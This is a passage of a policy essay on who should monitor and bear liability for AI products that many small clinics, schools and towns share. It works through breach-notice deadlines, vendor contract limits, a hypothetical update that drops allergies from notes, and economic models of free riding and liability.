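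Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer to the financial model. As introduced, it let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, including parts of the National Health Service. It also regulated medium-sized and large managed service providers, but its size limit excluded the small local IT firms that a village council might use. Organisations within its scope had 24 hours to send a first incident report and 72 hours to send a full one. A laboratory company that tests blood for several hospitals could qualify as a critical supplier. The bill didn't treat schools or town councils as essential services, so a vendor that served only them could not qualify. A critical supplier also had to supply the essential service directly, which would usually exclude a model developer whose customer is the product vendor.

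The United States has no comparable way to designate a supplier to schools, towns or clinics. HIPAA gives federal officials authority over vendors that handle patient data, but nobody collects contract registers like those DORA requires, so officials could not easily identify the vendor whose failure would affect the most clinics.

### What contracts add

A contract can require things the law doesn't, but a small institution usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Those terms commonly limit the vendor's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have included such a limit. Vendors that build products on these companies' models and are subject to that limit have little reason to offer their own customers a higher one.

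Suppose a clinic pays $3,000 a year for its note-writing app, and a thief steals the records of 1,200 patients from the vendor. If letters and credit monitoring cost $20 per patient, the clinic's bill is $24,000, of which it can recover at most $3,000 under its contract. It could negotiate a higher limit for data breaches, as larger customers often do. But if the vendor has 1,000 such clinics, its yearly income is $3 million and their combined bill is $24 million. A promise to pay each clinic in full would be worth little if they all claimed at once, unless the vendor had enough insurance to cover the claims.

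The right to audit a vendor has a similar weakness. A vendor can't let 1,000 clinics inspect its systems separately, so it usually offers them a report from an outside auditor. These reports typically cover security controls, such as who can open the database, but not whether the AI's answers are accurate. A clinic that wants evidence of accuracy has to ask for test results, ideally for each new version.

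American school districts have a better starting point in the National Data Privacy Agreement, a standard contract drawn up by a consortium of school and state bodies. The 2020 version requires the vendor to notify the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach, and lets the district audit the vendor's security once a year or after a breach. If the vendor agrees, other districts in the state can adopt the same terms by signing one page, so a district with no lawyer can benefit from terms a larger one negotiated. The agreement covers pupils' data and does not require the vendor to give notice when it changes the model.

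Contract terms on model changes are the least developed. Developers usually announce when they will retire a model, and Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice for public models. Such policies don't protect against a sudden government order like the one in June 2026, and they don't cover small changes to a model or its servers. The notice also goes to the product vendor, which may not pass it on. A clinic has no contract with the developer, so it can't enforce the developer's promises.

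A useful clause would require the product vendor to name the model, give advance notice of changes to the model or its instructions, keep version records for a fixed time, and tell customers promptly about any fault that may have affected their records. The EU has published template contract clauses for public bodies buying AI, which a European town or buying group could use as a starting point.

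### One breach at three institutions

Suppose a clinic, a school district and a town in rural New York all use one vendor. On 1 March the vendor discovers that a thief has copied records belonging to all three. The table shows the latest dates if everyone uses all the time allowed and the contracts set no shorter deadlines.

| Institution | What the vendor must do | What the institution must then do |
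|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Tell the clinic by 30 April | Tell patients by 29 June; if more than 500 are affected, also tell the federal health department and local media |
| School district | Tell the district by 8 March | Tell the state education department by 18 March and families by 7 May |
| Town | Tell the town immediately | Report the incident to the state within 72 hours of learning of it, and notify residents as state law and the town's own policy require |

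The clinic's patients could wait almost four months to hear of the breach, although the thief took their records on the same day as the pupils'. The clinic might have less time than the table shows, because if the vendor legally counts as its agent, the clinic's 60 days also start on 1 March and could run out on the day it first hears of the breach. The school district must also report to the state within 72 hours, because New York's 2025 law on municipal cyber incidents covers districts as well as towns.

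All three institutions depend on the vendor for the facts about a breach, as Canvas customers did, but the law makes them responsible for most of the notices. Someone at the clinic has to find out which patients were affected, check their addresses, write the letter and answer the phone. New York makes a school's vendor pay for the notices if the vendor was at fault for the breach, while the clinic has to rely on its contract. If the breach affected 1,000 clinics, each would have to do the same work unless it asked the vendor to do it. After the Change Healthcare attack in 2024, the federal health department confirmed that the company could notify patients on behalf of the clinics and hospitals affected.

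If an update had instead made the clinic's app drop the word "not" from one note in 200, none of these deadlines would have applied. The vendor could have fixed the app without telling anyone, and the clinic would still have been responsible to its patients for the notes its doctors had signed.

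## Who should do the monitoring

Today a clinic's doctors are held responsible for a faulty visit note, even if only the vendor could have found the fault in time. Lawmakers, courts and buying groups could divide the monitoring differently. Four questions help to decide how: who can see the failure, who can stop it, who can do so most cheaply, and who loses if nobody does. With AI products, the answers usually point to more than one organisation, which leaves room for disagreement about who should do the monitoring.

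### An update that leaves out allergies

Suppose 1,000 clinics use the same note-taking app, and each writes 100 notes a week, ten of them for patients who mention a drug allergy. The model developer releases a version that writes more concisely, and the app vendor, whose own instructions already ask for short notes, switches to it. Neither company has made an obvious mistake, but the app now leaves out one allergy in ten. Each clinic gets about one note a week with a missing allergy, which adds up to about 1,000 a week across all the clinics.

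Most of the omissions do no harm, because the allergy is already on the patient's chart or a pharmacist asks about it. Occasionally a doctor trusts the note and prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient. The omission is hard to spot because the note looks exactly like one for a patient with no allergies. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, reports that clinicians are responsible for these mistakes whether or not they used AI to write the note. No malpractice case over these tools had become public by September 2026, though a doctor and lawyer Brady interviewed warned that some may exist.

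### Why the cheapest checker may not check

The idea of giving a duty to whoever can prevent harm most cheaply comes from *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. He wanted accident law to depend less on fault and courts to place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it and then act. *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, lists three kinds of cost that the law should keep low in total: the harm and the precautions against it, spreading losses, and running the legal system. In the allergy case the vendor is probably the cheapest avoider, because one test of the update would protect every clinic. Sending 1,000 clinics to court separately would cost far more in lawyers' fees than settling the question once.

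But the party that can check most cheaply may have little reason to do it. In *Economics*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, Ross Anderson attributes many security failures more to wrong incentives than to technical errors. A clinic has such an incentive. Assume, generously, that one clinic could find any serious fault by checking every update thoroughly, and that the vendor would then repair the app for everyone. The checks would cost that clinic $5,000 a year, but if nobody checks, faults cost each clinic only $2,000 a year on average.

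| Yearly cost to one clinic | Another clinic checks | No other clinic checks |
|---|---|---|
| It checks | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| It doesn't check | $0 | $2,000 |

Each clinic saves money by not checking, whatever the others do. So none of them checks, and together they lose $2 million a year. A single $5,000 check, which would have cost each clinic $5 if split evenly, would have prevented that loss.

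The economist Hal Varian studied this kind of free riding in shared computer systems. His paper *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways people's efforts can combine. Protection may depend on everyone's total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or on the highest of several walls. Finding a fault in a shared app resembles the last case, since one good investigation is enough if the investigator tells everyone else.

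Varian shows that in that situation, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. Suppose the vendor could find the allergy fault for $1,000 but would lose only $500 if nobody found it, while one large hospital would lose $10,000 and could find it for $5,000. The hospital would do the checking, at five times what it would cost the vendor. If the app's customers are all small clinics, there may be no customer with enough at stake to check. Adding customers doesn't help either. In Varian's model with identical parties, total effort stays the same as their number grows, even though more effort would be worthwhile.

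#### When a neighbour's carelessness cancels out the benefit

Free riding depends on a clinic benefiting from other people's checks. But a clinic can also suffer when others fail to check, which reduces what it gains from its own precautions. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, illustrate this with two airlines deciding whether to scan luggage for bombs. Scanning costs 95. An airline that doesn't scan has a 10% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it accepted itself, and it exposes the other airline to a 20% chance of the same loss from a transferred bag.

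If the other airline scans, scanning is worthwhile because it costs 95 and prevents an expected loss of 100. If the other doesn't, scanning still leaves an expected loss of 200 from transferred bags, for a total expected cost of 295, compared with 280 for doing nothing. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one where both airlines scan and pay 95 each, and one where neither scans and each expects to lose 280.

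The problem is worse on a computer network because one infected machine can attack all the others, whereas a bag ends up on one plane. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formulas, with ten parties and the same probabilities, being the only party to protect itself is worth about 82 to an airline but only about 13 to a computer owner.

Clinics that exchange records are in a similar position. A clinic that checks all its own notes can still receive a referral letter from a neighbour whose app left out an allergy. The airline example also suggests a remedy, because getting a few parties to act can persuade the rest. A charge of just over 15 on any airline that didn't scan would make scanning the cheaper choice, even for an airline whose rival did nothing.

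### Six candidates

| Candidate | Can it see the missing allergies? | Can it stop them? | Cost of checking | What it loses if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Hardly; it handles text from thousands of products | Yes, by keeping the old version available | Low for general tests, high for each separate use | Little |
| Product vendor | Yes, as a drop in the number of notes that list an allergy | Yes, for every clinic at once | Lowest | Some customers, and damages up to any limit in its contracts |
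| Clinic | About one faulty note a week | Only at its own site | High | Harm to its patients, and malpractice claims |
| Pooled sector body | Yes, if clinics send in results | No, but it can warn them | Low per clinic | Little of its own |
| Government supervisor | Usually only after somebody reports a problem | Yes, if the law covers the product | Moderate, and taxpayers pay | Public confidence |
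| Insurer | Only through claims, perhaps years later | No, but it can change its terms | Low if it reuses others' tests | Claims, unless its policies exclude AI |

#### The model developer

One test by the developer could protect every product built on its model, including those whose vendors never test. But such a test would probably have missed the allergy fault, which arose from the combination of the new version and the vendor's instructions. A developer can't test its model with every customer's instructions. It can more easily announce changes early, describe how the new version behaves differently, and keep the old one running while vendors test.

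#### The product vendor

The vendor could find this fault without listening to any recordings. About 10,000 of the 100,000 weekly notes list an allergy before the update, and about 9,000 do afterwards. Chance would normally move the weekly total by about 95, so the vendor would see the drop clearly after one working day. A single clinic would see its weekly count fall from ten notes to nine, which it could not distinguish from chance.

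The vendor has to think of counting allergies, and its contracts have to let it process the notes for that purpose. A drop in the count doesn't prove that the notes got worse, since the old version might have been inventing allergies, so somebody at a clinic has to compare a few notes with what the patients said. The vendor also won't automatically hear about the patient who had a reaction.

Vendors also have reason to play down what they find, because announcing a problem can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. During the Canvas breach, Instructure described an emergency shutdown as scheduled maintenance. A duty to monitor therefore does little for clinics unless the vendor must also disclose the results to someone outside the company.

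According to Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws inside the systems. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That objection has some force for an app that drafts appointment reminders but much less for one that records allergies, and a weekly count adds little burden.

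School and town bodies have so far focused on getting information and contract rights. Neither the American school districts' standard privacy agreement nor the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet requires the vendor to monitor for wrong answers.

#### The institution

Only the clinic can find out whether the patient has an allergy and whether a missing line led to a bad prescription. It also chose the app, decides how much staff rely on it, and can stop using it immediately. These are good reasons to make the clinic responsible for reporting what it sees, but weaker reasons to make it responsible for discovering the fault, because one odd note a week looks like an ordinary mistake. A nurse who knew to check patients with a known allergy would find a pattern in about a month, but nobody can tell in advance which item an update will drop.

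Even organisations with specialist staff struggle to reconstruct what their AI tools have done. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) cites a survey of 459 security, compliance and technology professionals, half of whom said they couldn't produce a complete record of AI access to data within one business day. Balonis works for Kiteworks, the security company that ran the survey. A clinic without security or compliance staff is unlikely to do better.

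#### The pooled sector body

A pooled body can combine the clinics' observations with the vendor's counts, and it has no product of its own that a bad result could discredit. But it is hard to fund, because a clinic that refuses to pay still gets the repaired app after the pool finds a fault. If a small team costs $600,000 a year, each of the 1,000 clinics owes $600. If 800 refuse for that reason, the remaining 200 owe $3,000 each, and more of them will leave. MS-ISAC, the security group for state and local governments, now faces this risk because it has to charge for membership. Including the fee in the price of the app would prevent the problem, but the vendor must not then control the pool's budget.

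The pool also needs access to version records and test accounts, which the vendor can refuse. Members could then agree to buy only from vendors that cooperate. Kunreuther and Heal describe a comparable arrangement in which an airline association would require its members to check bags and let them refuse bags transferred from airlines that don't. A buying rule like this works only if the members have another acceptable vendor to choose.

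Doctors' organisations could contribute the medical standards. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the American Medical Association says it will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions. A common definition of a serious error would make the clinics' error counts comparable, but somebody would still have to collect them.

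#### The government supervisor

A supervisor can order a vendor to hand over records, to warn every customer and to withdraw an update. It can also impose the same duty on all vendors, so a careful one doesn't lose business to a cheaper rival that skips testing.

The main objection to monitoring by a supervisor is that it would be too slow. The American law on reporting cyberattacks was passed in 2022, and operators were still waiting for its final rule in November 2026. In the allergy case, a delay of even one month means about 4,000 more faulty notes. A supervisor is better suited to setting requirements in advance than to watching each update.

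The Food and Drug Administration may also lack authority over the product, because it regulates only software that counts as a medical device, and a note-taking app usually doesn't. According to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026), the United States has no national governance structure for AI outside that category, and the limited powers of the Federal Trade Commission and the health department's civil rights office don't fill the gap. Bettelheim reports that the Food and Drug Administration is considering a new framework for AI devices. Even a strict one would leave out most note-taking apps.

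#### The insurer

Insurers have money at stake, and they can require customers to keep recordings for 90 days as a condition of cover. Kunreuther and Heal explain why competition weakens this incentive. An insurer normally pays its own customer's losses no matter who caused them, so it gains nothing when that customer's precautions protect a clinic insured elsewhere. A single insurer that covered every clinic would gain from those precautions, so it would have reason to reward them with lower premiums.

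A state insurance pool for clinics could come close to that position. Most private insurers are far from it, and many can now exclude AI losses, which costs them much less than monitoring a vendor.

### The argument over liability

Legislators don't have to tell a vendor how to monitor its product. They can make it pay for the harm and let it decide. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *liability for accidents* (2008) sets out the reasoning. If a company spends x on care, an accident that does harm h has probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of care is the one that minimises

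x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. It therefore bears the cost of both precautions and harm, and chooses the level of care that minimizes their sum. Under a negligence rule, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court required. If the court sets that standard correctly, meeting it is the company's cheapest option.

The table uses invented figures for an update that would do $1 million of harm across the 1,000 clinics if it were faulty.

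| Vendor spends on testing | Chance of a fault | Testing plus expected harm | Vendor's cost if it pays a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | 4% | $60,000 | $24,000 |
| $50,000 | 2% | $70,000 | $52,000 |

The combined cost of testing and harm is lowest when the vendor spends $20,000 on testing, and a vendor that had to pay for all the harm would spend that amount. If its contracts limit what it pays to a tenth of the harm, its cheapest choice is not to test at all.

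#### The doctors' case

The AMA has made the most detailed recent case for moving liability away from users. Its framework, published on 29 October 2026, divides responsibility among developers, doctors and the organisations that deploy AI. In its press release, the AMA said it wants "clear accountability to protect patients". According to Balonis, health care organisations would be responsible for how they choose, govern and monitor a tool, and doctors for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which decide who covers whose losses.

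Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data. Hospitals, insurers or technology vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

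The AMA argues that doctors can't be expected to act as the safeguard between AI and patients when so much of the system is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In its example, which resembles the allergy case, an AI tool recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor has no way to check the tool's inputs. An earlier AMA principle, similar to Calabresi's test, would place liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm (Nashville Medical News, *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*).

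The AMA represents the doctors these laws would protect, and shielding them completely would weaken a useful check. A doctor who remembers the patient mentioning penicillin can correct the note in seconds, more easily than anyone else. The AMA's division of duties is also hard to apply to very small practices. If two doctors own the clinic and chose the app themselves, they are both the doctors and the health care organisation, so they keep the duty to monitor.

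Varian's analysis supports dividing the liability. When one party could do all the work, charging it for everyone's losses produces the right amount of effort. When the result depends on the least careful party, full compensation gives those who receive it less reason to take care, so Varian concludes that such cases need a negligence rule. The allergy case includes both situations. One vendor can find the fault for everyone, but each clinic then has to correct its own charts, and a clinic that expected full payment for any harm might not hurry.

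#### What courts can do

Contracts can shield AI vendors from liability. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved software for detecting heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are now concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. If that continues, such clauses may protect vendors less.

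Proving the cause will remain difficult. Medical Brief quotes a co-author of the October 2025 JAMA Summit report on AI in health care, who warned that the parties may blame one another and may already have shifted liability by contract. Another co-author, Michelle Mello of Stanford's law school, thought courts could resolve the legal questions, but that this would take time and the uncertainty would raise everyone's costs in the meantime. In the allergy case, the developer could blame the vendor's instructions, the vendor could blame the new model, and both could point out that a doctor signed the note.

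#### Prices and small markets

Vendors would pass some of the cost of liability on to their customers. This cost isn't entirely new, since clinics and patients already bear the harm. But part of it is fixed, so vendors with few customers would have to charge each one more. If insurance and legal work cost $150,000 a year, a vendor with 1,000 clinics would have to charge each of them $150 more a year. A vendor with 50 clinics would have to charge $3,000 more, which would double the price of a $3,000 app. The smaller vendor might leave the market, and its customers would probably move to the large vendor, which would increase the shared risk.

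Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting vendors from liability if they meet a clear testing standard, or by letting small vendors buy insurance together. Leaving liability with doctors also has a drawback, since concern about it makes them hesitate to adopt AI, according to the AMA's comments on the White House's AI action plan.

The US government has considered a similar shift for software security. In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed making companies liable for insecure software, while protecting those that followed recognised secure practices. It argued that those most able to prevent harm should be responsible, not users. Congress passed no such law, and the Trump administration's strategy of March 2026 put more emphasis on reducing the regulatory burden.

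### Proposals that divide the work

Under the AMA's division of responsibilities, companies disclose a product's limits, health care organisations monitor it and doctors use their judgement. Each party can do its part, but if each organisation monitors only itself, nobody compares the 1,000 clinics. A vendor's performance report from before the update wouldn't cover the missing allergies.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to what the allergy case needs because it requires vendors of high-risk products to monitor them across all their customers. But the note-taking app may not count as high-risk, and the clinics would have no right to see the results.

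Liability of the kind the 2023 strategy proposed would give vendors a reason to close security holes such as those in MOVEit. It wouldn't apply to the missing allergies, because the app's performance declined without anyone breaking into it.

ECRI's voluntary network accepts reports of AI errors even if the software isn't a medical device, and ECRI's contract with the Food and Drug Administration could add measured error rates for AI devices. But ECRI can't compel a vendor to do anything, and people can't report omissions they don't notice.

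A buying group could write the missing duties into its contracts, requiring the vendor to count allergies, medicines and doses after every update, send the counts to a pooled body within a day, and fund the checks through the price of the app. This would need no new law, but clinics outside the group would have no right to see the results, and a vendor without serious competitors could refuse the terms. The same kind of contract could cover wrong answers about garden sheds from a town's permit assistant, which none of the other proposals cover.
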